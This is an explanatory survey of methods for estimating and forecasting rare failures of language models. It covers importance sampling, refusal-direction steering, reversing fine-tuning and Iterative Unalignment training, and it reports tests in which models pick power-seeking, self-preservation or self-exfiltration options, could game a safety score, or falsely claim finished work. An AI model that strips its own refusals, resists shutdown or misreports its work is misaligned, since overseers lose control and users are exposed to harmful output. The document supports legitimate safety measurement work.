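Many programs are also hard to prove anything about. Ray and Thakkar took 601 programs from a software-verification competition and removed those that their tool, DiSE, could not handle, that ran too long or that had no variable input. DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59 of the remaining 126. It doesn't support floating-point arithmetic, the calculations with decimals that neural networks normally rely on. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

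The calculation also assumes that the tester knows w. Suppose the tester believes that the unproven region receives one input in a million and runs 3,000 tests there without a failure. If the region actually receives one input in 1,000, those tests show only that the program fails on at most one input in a million, which is 1,000 times weaker than the target.

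## Estimating the rate of failures too rare to observe directly

Software that checks a secret token (a password that one program sends to another) should take the same time whether the token is nearly right or completely wrong. An ordinary comparison can stop at the first character that differs, so an attacker who times many guesses may be able to work out the secret piece by piece. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, training it further on selected examples, to write a secure comparison. They then wanted to know whether the training had made insecure code rarer.

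If a tester runs each version of the model 2,000 times on the same prompt, typically neither will fail. This puts the upper bound on each version's failure probability at 0.15%, but the tester still can't tell which version is safer. Direct testing took about 350,000 runs to show that the fine-tuning had helped. Several research groups have looked for ways to measure such rare failures with fewer runs. Most of their methods make failures more common by a known amount and then correct for it.

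### Importance sampling

Let f(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y to a certain prompt. The per-prompt failure probability, q, is the sum of f(y) over all the answers that count as failures. Now take a modified model that gives answer y with probability g(y). Multiplying and dividing each term by g(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

q = Σ f(y) = Σ g(y) × [f(y)/g(y)].

The right-hand side is an average over the modified model's answers, in which each failure counts as f(y)/g(y) and every other answer as zero. The tester can therefore estimate it by running the modified model n times, adding up the weights of the failures, and dividing by n. If the modified model produces a particular failure 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the modified model can produce every failure that the original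 can.

Suppose the failure rate q is 10^−4. In 1,000 direct runs, the expected number of failures is 0.1, and the relative error (the standard error divided by q) is √((1 − q)/(nq)), or 316%. Suppose also that a modified model fails 10% of the time and every failure has a weight of 0.001. Its weighted average is also 10^−4, but 1,000 runs give about 100 failures and a relative error of 9.5%. Direct testing would need about 1.1 million runs to reach the same relative error.

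Real weights vary from one failure to another, which makes the estimate less precise. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If r is the modified model's failure rate, and v is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average, then

(relative error)² = [(1 − r)/r + v/r] / n.

The first part shrinks as failures become more common. The second is zero only when all failures have the same weight. In the example, v = 10 would raise the relative error from 9.5% to 33%.

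Keeping the weights similar is hard with language models, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the modified model gave every token of a 200-token failure a probability 5% lower than the original did, that failure would have a weight of about 28,500. A good modified model therefore has to fail often, but in much the same ways as the original.

### Steering a model towards failure

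Angell and colleagues make their modified model by changing the original's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They average the activations separately over sets of harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with refusing, and removing part of it while the model writes makes refusals less common. Removing more of it produces more failures but also makes the weights vary more.

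Two adjustments keep the modified model close to the original. One blends the two models' probabilities for each token. The other switches to the original model after the first few tokens, so that later tokens do not affect the weight. To choose the settings, the researchers generate answers to a tenth of the requests using many random combinations of settings. They then pick the combination that gives the highest probability to the failures they found, counting each failure in proportion to its weight. This favours a model whose failures resemble the original's. They use the same combination for all the requests.

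The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 direct runs. For instance, it could estimate a q of around 10^−4 from 500 samples. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts. The reduction in samples is far smaller than in the example above, where every failure had the same weight. The comparison is rough for the rarest failures, because even 10,000 direct runs measure them poorly.

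A second check used the paraphrases described earlier. For each of 100 requests, the researchers took the paraphrase with the highest estimated failure probability and ran it 100 times. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these paraphrases, compared with 11% of the original requests. The high estimates therefore seem broadly right, but this check doesn't test the low ones.

### Running fine-tuning backwards

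ALE, Reichherzer and colleagues' method, uses the fine-tuning itself to make failures more common. If fine-tuning made a failure rarer, reversing the change should bring it back, and going further in that direction should make it more common than it was before fine-tuning.

The first step, "amplify", combines the token probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models:

log f_α = log f_original + α(log f_original − log f_tuned) − a constant,

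where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the original. Suppose that at some point in an answer the odds of an insecure token against a secure one are 1 to 1,000 in the original model and 1 to 4,000 in the fine-tuned one. Each increase of 1 in α multiplies these odds by four, so at α = 3 they are 64 to 1,000.

The second step, "locate", chooses α. As α rises, the logarithm of the failure rate tends to increase in a nearly straight line, then flattens as the rate approaches 100%. The best α is near the top of the straight section, where failures are common but the line can still be extrapolated back to the original rate. Finding it by counting failures would require grading answers at many values of α. ALE instead infers the curve's shape from how far the token probabilities have moved from the original model's, which requires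 no grading. For the secret-token prompt, ALE used 128 ungraded answers per setting and chose α = 4.5, the top of the range that the researchers had picked by eye from graded answers.

The third step, "estimate", uses one batch of 1,024 graded answers at the chosen α. The share of failures gives one point on the line, and the same failures also give its slope. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of f_α(y) over all failures, so

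d log P/dα = the average, over failures, of d log f_α(y)/dα.

The tester can calculate the right-hand side from the token probabilities, without measuring the failure rate at a second value of α. In one batch for the secret-token prompt, 124 of the 1,024 answers (12.1%) were failures. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units of α further down. If the slope were 1.5, its failure rate would be 12.1% × e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of three.

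Reichherzer and colleagues checked ALE against direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 of them for one-line expressions and 12 for complete functions. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of the 41 cases, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. In a larger set of 49, using the 1,024 graded answers for direct testing would have found no failures in 30 cases.

ALE mainly reduces the number of answers that need grading. The 1,024 answers do not include the ungraded ones used to choose α. With those included, the one-line expressions took about 50,000 answers, of which about 14,000 were graded. The researchers also tried importance sampling on the same family of models, using Angell and colleagues' method of choosing the settings. It needed about 56,000 answers, all graded, and was more accurate, with a typical error of a factor of 1.19 compared with 1.36 for ALE.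 ALE's advantage would matter most if a person had to read each answer, but in these tests a short program did the grading.

ALE gives no estimate if more than half the batch fails, because the line has probably begun to flatten by then. More than half failed on one further task, where the estimates would have been about 11 and 71 times too high. The researchers added the rule after collecting the direct counts for that task, so its success there is weak evidence that it will prevent other errors.

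### Training a model to fail

Yang and colleagues train the modified model using a method called Iterative Unalignment, which rewards the model for moving towards the failure and penalises it for departing from the original model's token probabilities. The method adjusts the penalty during training according to how much the weights vary.

Their tests reach much rarer events because the researchers chose events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately. One such event is a certain word appearing somewhere in a short text. At each step of an ordinary run, the model computes the chance that this word will come next. Adding up these chances until the word first appears or the text ends gives, on average, the probability of the event. Even runs in which the word never appears therefore provide information, so the researchers could check estimates for events as rare as one in a billion.

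For 50-token texts from the small model GPT-2, and events with probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7, the method needed about 1,100 runs to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Direct testing would need about 92 million runs. The method also required a training run with 38,400 texts for each event, but it still used about 950 times less computing in total.

For more common events, training uses more computing than it saves. When the event was three common words appearing in a certain order, which had a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 59 times as much computing as direct testing. It also worked less well when three words could appear in any order, because the model had to learn to produce all the orders. Real failures may be even harder to train for than words, since a model can learn to use a certain word simply by being rewarded for giving it a higher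 probability. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command.

### Following promising partial answers

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and choose which of its unfinished answers to continue. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) borrowed this approach from simulations of molecules. Suppose a model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 1%. At a checkpoint, 98 look harmless and two look like they might turn harmful. The method then continues 50 answers of each kind. The 50 copies of the two suspicious answers share their combined weight of 2%, so each has 0.04%, and the 50 harmless answers share the other 98%. If five of the suspicious copies end in failure and none of the harmless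 answers do, the estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%.

The estimate is correct on average no matter how the tester groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it less precise. The early part of an answer may give a grader little to score, so Liu and colleagues group answers by the model's activations at first and by the grader's score later.

The gains so far are modest. In one test, a very small model had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of continuing a children's story in a toxic way. Averaged over 40 repeats, estimates from the best groupings were within about 5% of the direct estimate. That agreement is partly luck, because the direct estimate has a relative error of about 28%, with only 13 failures in about a million runs. A single estimate from 14,336 samples had a relative error of about 160%, compared with 240% for direct testing, so the method needed about half as many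 samples for the same accuracy. When Liu and colleagues grouped answers by the grader's score alone, the method did worse than direct testing.

On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the method did better than two other methods given the same number of samples. For one request about illegal goods, direct testing found a failure rate of 0.25%. The method's estimates averaged 0.31%, while those from Angell and colleagues' method averaged 0.57%. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which trains a guide to steer partial answers towards failure, found no failures. These averages come from only five repeats.

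Weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues first ran all three methods with a strict definition of toxic stories, then counted milder ones as failures too, without generating any new text. The true rate rose from about 0.004% to 0.029%. The other two methods gave about 0.012%, because they had concentrated on the original kind of failure. The weighted-ensemble estimates stayed within about 14% of the direct estimate. A developer who revises a safety policy could reuse weighted-ensemble samples in the same way.

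### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Research on estimating very low probabilities from a language model's internals began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center. Wu and Hilton ran their model at temperature zero on random inputs, so the randomness came from the prompt rather than from sampling the answer. They were therefore estimating p over a distribution of contexts, for a system like B in the first section.

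A failure meant the model choosing a certain token, which happened for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for direct testing to find most of these failures. To get reference values, the researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs, which was practical because the models had at most four layers.

Importance sampling, here a search for inputs that lead to the target token, gave the best estimates, but it must find at least one such input to give an estimate above zero. Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability without finding any. They recorded the model's activations just before it scores the tokens and split each recording into two uncorrelated parts. They then combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 recordings into 4.3 billion combinations, and calculated how often these would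 produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, and being uncorrelated does not guarantee this. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than direct testing.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) replaced the independence assumption with a series of stages in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. A probability of 10^−8 is the product of eight probabilities of 10%. A tester could start with 1,000 recorded activations, keep the 100 that come closest to producing the target token, copy and slightly alter them to get back to 1,000, and repeat. If the target token appears after eight stages, the estimate is 0.1^8. The altered activations have to be ones that real inputs might cause. Parulekar and Liu checked this with a statistical model fitted to real activations, and any error in that model carries over to the estimate.

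Which method is better depends on how much overestimates and underestimates matter. When they counted about equally, the staged method beat Wu and Hilton's combinations on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the combinations could do better because they tended to overestimate. Importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's results using the known answers, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu designed a measure that stays finite.

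### What access each method needs

None of these methods works through an ordinary chat window, and the tests so far involve fairly small models and short texts.

| Method | What the tester needs | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The model's weights, and examples of harmful and harmless requests | Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) |
| ALE | All token probabilities from the model before and after fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B |
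| Yang and colleagues | The model's weights, and a training signal related to the failure | Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) |
| Liu and colleagues | The ability to copy and continue unfinished answers; activations for the best results | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Parulekar and Liu | Activations from the last layer | A four-layer model |

A developer has all of this for its own models, while outside testers usually have it only for open-weight ones. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to reasoning models and long conversations, though testing conversations would also require a simulated user.

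### Failures that the modified model rarely produces

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate without any warning sign. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of 5 in 100,000, so that q is 10^−4. The modified model produces the first kind 10% of the time but the second only once in 100,000 runs. Failures of the first kind then have a weight of 0.0005, and those of the second a weight of 5. In 1,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that the second kind never appears. If it doesn't, the tester will see about 100 failures with identical weights and estimate q at about 5 in 100,000, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of 9.5%. In the other 1% of cases, a single failure of the second kind will make the estimate about 50 times too high.

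These errors cancel on average, so the estimate is still unbiased. Its true relative error is about 500%, worse than that of 1,000 direct runs. If the second kind made up 99% of all failures, the usual estimate would be 100 times too low and would look just as precise.

Reichherzer and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests on complete functions. They measured coverage, which is the share of failures from direct testing whose exact program also appeared among the amplified failures. The table shows five of the 12 results. An estimate of 1 would match the direct count. Reweighting means importance sampling on ALE's own batch.

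| Task and stage of fine-tuning | Failures in direct runs | Coverage | ALE estimate ÷ direct | Reweighting ÷ direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, step 10 | 21 of 175,104 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| File conversion, step 8 | 5 of 50,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| File conversion, step 9 | 8 of 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Encryption, step 7 | 20 of 5,120 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Search patterns, step 10 | 29 of 150,016 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

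In the first row, reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran only from 0.8% to 2% of the direct rate, so the estimate looked precise. In the second row, one rare failure happened to appear and pushed the estimate far too high.

The file-conversion task shows how an estimate can miss a kind of failure. Fine-tuning had taught the model to load files with a safe function, so reversing the fine-tuning encourages it to use an unsafe one. But training had suppressed that mistake by steps 8 and 9. In every failed direct run at those steps, the model used the safe function and left out an error check.

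ALE's straight line did better than reweighting in these cases, but it also contains no information about failures missing from the batch. Its close match at step 8 may be partly luck, since at step 9 it was too low by a factor of eight.

Making failures more common does not guarantee accurate estimates. In a separate experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues raised α above the value set by ALE and reweighted the failures. With α two units higher, all 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts. With α three units higher, the typical error was only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. A single answer had supplied 99% of that estimate at the lower setting, and it did not appear at the higher one.

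The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It drops when a few failures have most of the total weight. In the example with two kinds of failure, it would usually be at its maximum, because all the failures the tester saw would have the same weight. Yang and colleagues use a version of it to guide training, but warn that it can stay high while the modified model misses whole groups of failures.

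Comparing two methods can show that an estimate is unreliable, but it doesn't always. In the encryption example at step 10, the line and the reweighted estimate differed by a factor of 100, so a tester with no direct count would have known that at least one was wrong. At step 9 of the file-conversion task, they differed by only a factor of three, even though both were far too low. Coverage would be a better guide, but measuring it requires the large direct test that these methods are meant to avoid.

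We can't check the lowest estimates by counting failures directly. Angell and colleagues estimate a failure rate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, but even 10,000 direct runs without a failure would leave an upper bound nearly 60 million times higher. The estimate covers the kinds of failure the steered model showed, and there may be others.

Importance sampling gives a lower confidence bound on the true failure rate, q. Because the weights are never negative and the estimate is correct on average, the estimate can exceed 20 times q at most 5% of the time. A tester can therefore be 95% confident that q is at least a twentieth of the estimate. Importance sampling gives no similar upper bound, so the tester still needs runs of the unmodified model, which bound the rate of failures of every kind.

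## Forecasting the worst of many deployment queries from a small test

The methods in the previous section estimate the failure probability q of one prompt at a time. Developers also need to know about untested prompts. After 1,000 test prompts without a failure, for example, they may want to know how often the worst of the next 100,000 will fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

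The forecasts start from each test prompt's q, the probability that the model fails on it, because a single pass reveals little about q. A model that passes 1,000 prompts once each may have a highest q of one in 100 or one in a billion, and only measuring q shows how close the model is to failing.

The highest values matter most because q can differ between prompts by many powers of ten. If 990 prompts have a q of 10^−8, nine have 10^−5 and one has 10^−2, that one prompt accounts for 99% of the expected failures.

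### Three measures of risk

For n deployment prompts with failure probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the *worst-query risk* is the highest of these probabilities. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of all prompts whose q is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%, so it counts only prompts that fail routinely. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once:

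1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no prompt fails often. If each of 100,000 prompts has a q of one in 50,000, the worst-query risk is 0.002%, but the aggregate risk is 86% (1 − e^−2). Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments.

If the prompts are independent draws from one distribution, the average aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the overall failure probability from the first section. A tester could estimate p by averaging q over the test prompts, but this average will usually be too low if most of the risk comes from prompts too rare to appear in the test.

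### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues use Q(n) as their forecast of the worst-query risk among n prompts. They first convert each measured q into a score,

ψ = −log(−log q),

using natural logarithms. The score is −2.63 for a q of one in a million, −0.83 for 10% and 2.25 for 90%. It has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores can never give a probability above 100%.

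Next, they rank the m test prompts and take the ten highest scores. The method treats the i-th highest as the score that a share S = i/(m + 1) of all prompts would exceed. Ordinary least squares then fits a line,

log S = aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer prompts exceed a higher score. One prompt in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n, so the forecast is

ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

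The line is easier to understand if we write q as 10^−x, because each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies x by the same factor. Suppose the line from a test of 1,000 prompts implies that one prompt in 100 has a q above 10^−8 and one in 1,000 has a q above 10^−6. Here x falls from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast is 10^−4.5 for 10,000 prompts and 10^−3.375, or 0.04%, for 100,000. In this example, a is about −8.0 and b is about −27.9. The table extends the line further.

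| Deployment prompts | Forecast worst-query risk | Forecast aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.003% |
| 100,000 | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 1.3% | 26% |
| 100 million | 3.8% | 95% |

At 100 million prompts, at least one failure is very likely, although the worst prompt would fail only about 4% of the time. About 96% of p comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, so the average q in a typical test of 1,000 prompts would be far below p.

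### Why the line might be straight

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random values. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is similar to the central limit theorem but applies to maxima instead of averages. If the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable shape after suitable rescaling, that shape belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family.

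For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of exceeding a value x is 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β). When x is large, ε is small and this chance is close to ε, so the logarithm of the chance is approximately −(x − μ)/β, which is linear in x.

The theorem does not show that a language model's scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues argue for this by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Trying more prompts is also a kind of search, so they expect the best result to improve similarly.

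Even if the family is right, the line may not be straight at the ranks a test can reach. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, note that normally distributed scores belong to the Gumbel family but have a curved tail. For such scores, one prompt in 100 scores more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 scores more than 3.09. A line through these two points puts the one-in-100,000 score at 4.62, which is too high because the true value is 4.26. A tail that curves the other way would make the forecast too low.

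### Forecasts of harmful answers

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. They then measured the chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both (before safety training) would reply with one specific sentence containing the answer. They could calculate this chance from a model's token probabilities without generating a reply, so they could measure very small values of q exactly.

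They divided the prompts into separate test and deployment sets, then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment prompts. For comparison, they also used a log-normal method, fitting a normal distribution to all the test scores and calculating the expected maximum from it. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that a forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from a second experiment, described below.

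| Quantity forecast | Line through ten scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful answers | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful answers | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful answers | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large but much smaller than the log-normal method's factor of 250. When the test grew from 100 prompts to 1,000, the line's average error fell from a factor of about 100 to about 22, while the log-normal method barely improved. The line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

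Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72% of the time. Even someone who knew Q(n) exactly would underestimate the worst of n prompts about 63% of the time, because the chance that at least one of them exceeds Q(n) is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. Jones and colleagues' 50% benchmark for an unbiased method is therefore too low, and the line's 34% shows that it tends to forecast too high.

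The researchers acknowledge that a single fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for all harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 answers (500 for some substances) from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a key word. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. When no test prompt had a q above 50% but at least one deployment prompt did, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three times out of four.

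### Power-seeking and self-preservation

The second experiment tested for misaligned choices without attackers. Developers use system prompts to adapt a model to different jobs, and a rare system prompt might make it behave badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales, medicine and law, with various tones and levels of detail. It also wrote two-choice questions in which one option was misaligned. Of these, 41 were about seeking power, 33 about self-preservation and 33 about self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its weights or important information elsewhere. One question asked whether the model would resist or accept a temporary shutdown for necessary updates. In this experiment, q was the probability that the model would choose the misaligned option under a given system prompt.

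The average error of 0.06 means forecasts of the worst system prompt were typically within about 15%. Part of this accuracy comes from easy cases, where some test prompts already push the probability close to 100% and leave little room for error. On questions where no test prompt pushed it above 50%, the average error rose to 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues also warn that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in a more open-ended situation.

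### How much ten points can tell

The forecast depends on only ten scores, however many prompts the tester ran. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated how much error this causes when the tail is perfectly straight. For a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, the typical (root-mean-square) error is as large as the error from misjudging the number of deployment prompts by a factor of 25. Only a small part of this error comes from chance variation in the worst deployment prompt, which no forecast could remove.

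The line also tends to be too high, because the method assigns each of the top scores a fixed rank, but the highest-scoring prompt in a test is on average rarer than its rank implies. The fitted score therefore rises too quickly as prompts become rarer. In the same example, the average forecast for 891 prompts would be correct for about 2,400 prompts. Adjusting the assigned ranks can remove this bias, though most of the random error remains. The bias isn't a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the model and the test.

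Fitting more than ten scores reduces the noise but includes less extreme scores, which may not lie on the same line. Extrapolating further also increases the error from any curvature. For the normally distributed scores above, the forecast is 0.35 standard deviations too high at one in 100,000 and 1.7 too high at one in a billion.

Jones and colleagues could check the worst-query risk only up to 900 times the size of the test, from 100 prompts to 90,000. Their forecasts of aggregate risk went up to 500,000 queries, but they got the extra queries by reusing the same 100,000 prompts. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, since this only requires extending the line somewhat further. Nobody has tested that, and a one-in-a-billion prompt may fail for reasons that no prompt in a small test shares.

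### Kinds of prompt missing from the test

The forecast assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test can miss an important kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If scores on the common prompts are unrelated to scores on the attacks, no formula can predict the attack scores from a test that contains no attacks.

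Similar errors occurred with real conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They made forecasts from 44 prompts for 11 open-weight models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true worst-query risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size. These ratios come from small tests and are selected worst cases. In a related experiment with the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts for ten times as many prompts as the test contained were, on average, too low from tests of 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000, so a larger test does not guarantee a better forecast.

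Forecast error also grows when the mix of prompts changes between the test and deployment. The average squared error more than quadrupled when the test contained only the mildest kind of password request and the deployment contained the others. Attackers who adapt to a model would cause this kind of change. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting realistic test prompts through a small trial release, but they did not study changes in the mix. A language model wrote all their prompts, so their results do not show how well the method works on real traffic. OpenAI later used real traffic to check a different kind of forecast.

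Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its highest scores lie on a straight line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. On the WildChat prompts, the first attempts left the models replying mostly with asterisks. A gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2 and left ordinary replies almost unaffected. The training needs large sets of prompts with known scores. A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked longer replies from the password game for this and found no leaks after training.

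### New wordings and repeated attempts

Angell and colleagues criticised the use of fixed sentences and instead used their importance-sampling estimates of q to make forecasts for unseen prompts, without fitting a line. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a q of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 1% of test prompts have a q above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 100 new prompts will include at least one such prompt.

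The researchers applied this to the 7,725 paraphrases described earlier, using a random 30% as the test and the rest as the deployment. The forecasts were close to the actual results at several thresholds. But almost all of the 309 original requests would have had paraphrases in both groups, so this shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but not whether it can predict the effect of new requests. The method also cannot forecast anything worse than the worst test prompt. If no test prompt exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any n. Forecasting a worse prompt requires an assumption about the tail, such as the straight line.

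More accurate values of q could also improve that line, and Parulekar and Liu suggest using their estimates of rare events as its inputs. Errors in those estimates would carry over to the forecast, and taking the ten highest tends to select prompts whose q the tester has overestimated.

Risk also grows when people repeat the same prompts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) forecasts pass@k, here the share of prompts that produce at least one failure in k attempts. Earlier researchers made such forecasts by extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot of pass@k. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points on the plot all come from the same samples and differ in precision, and that the plot may become straight only at values of k larger than those tested. They instead fit a Beta distribution to the prompts' failure probabilities,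 and their forecasts were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods in every case they tried.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the same family of distributions. With parameters α and β, the share of prompts that have not failed after N attempts is approximately

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

when N is large, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For the Beta distribution in the first section, with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, this share falls from about 78% after 100 attempts to 50% after 10,000.

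Forecasts for new prompts and for repeated attempts need different data, so a test designed for one may be badly suited to the other. The growth of pass@k depends mainly on the prompts with the lowest q, so Kazdan and colleagues spend most of their samples on those. For the worst-query risk, which depends on the prompts with the highest q, Jones and colleagues suggest that a tester could stop sampling the others early.

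Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid extrapolation by working in stages, as Parulekar and Liu do, but with prompts instead of activations. This requires only a model's replies, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open-weight models. With as few as 200 prompts, they could estimate how often a model would write extremely long answers. But a mathematical procedure assembles their prompts from the tokens of another model, and the probabilities apply only to that artificial mix of prompts. Eshra and colleagues offer them for comparing models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

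## OpenAI's replay of past conversations before a release

Jones and colleagues used prompts written by a language model, but a company with a popular chatbot can start from its users' real prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI has an unreleased model write the next reply in conversations that people had with an older model, then uses the share of bad replies as a forecast of the failure probability p after release.

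### How a replay works

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, delete the rest, and let the new model reply. An automated system searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers then finalize the grading instructions, and a grader model measures how often each kind occurs. After the release, they apply the same instructions to real traffic and compare the rates.

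The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 are with the reasoning version of GPT-5.4, and roughly 200,000 each are with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 Thinking checked them for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are harmful content, such as harassment or extremist propaganda. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. For these nine, the grader could also read the model's written reasoning.

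The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. Both the forecasts and the later checks use only the remaining conversations, so a good match between them is not evidence about the excluded traffic. The same grader is also used for both. If it misses half of all failures, both rates will be half the true rate and will still match.

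OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. By then people had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks, but nobody on the team looked at the results from real traffic until the next day. The forecasts for the earlier models are retrospective.

### Predicting which failures will become more common

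OpenAI's usual safety reports rely on difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories. Across the three model changes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, that gives 27 cases in which both methods could predict whether a failure would become more or less common.

In 13 of these cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Over all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. Only the simulation was correct in five of the 13 cases, and there were no cases among the 13 where only the difficult prompts were correct. If the two methods were equally good, a five-to-nil split in the simulation's favour would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

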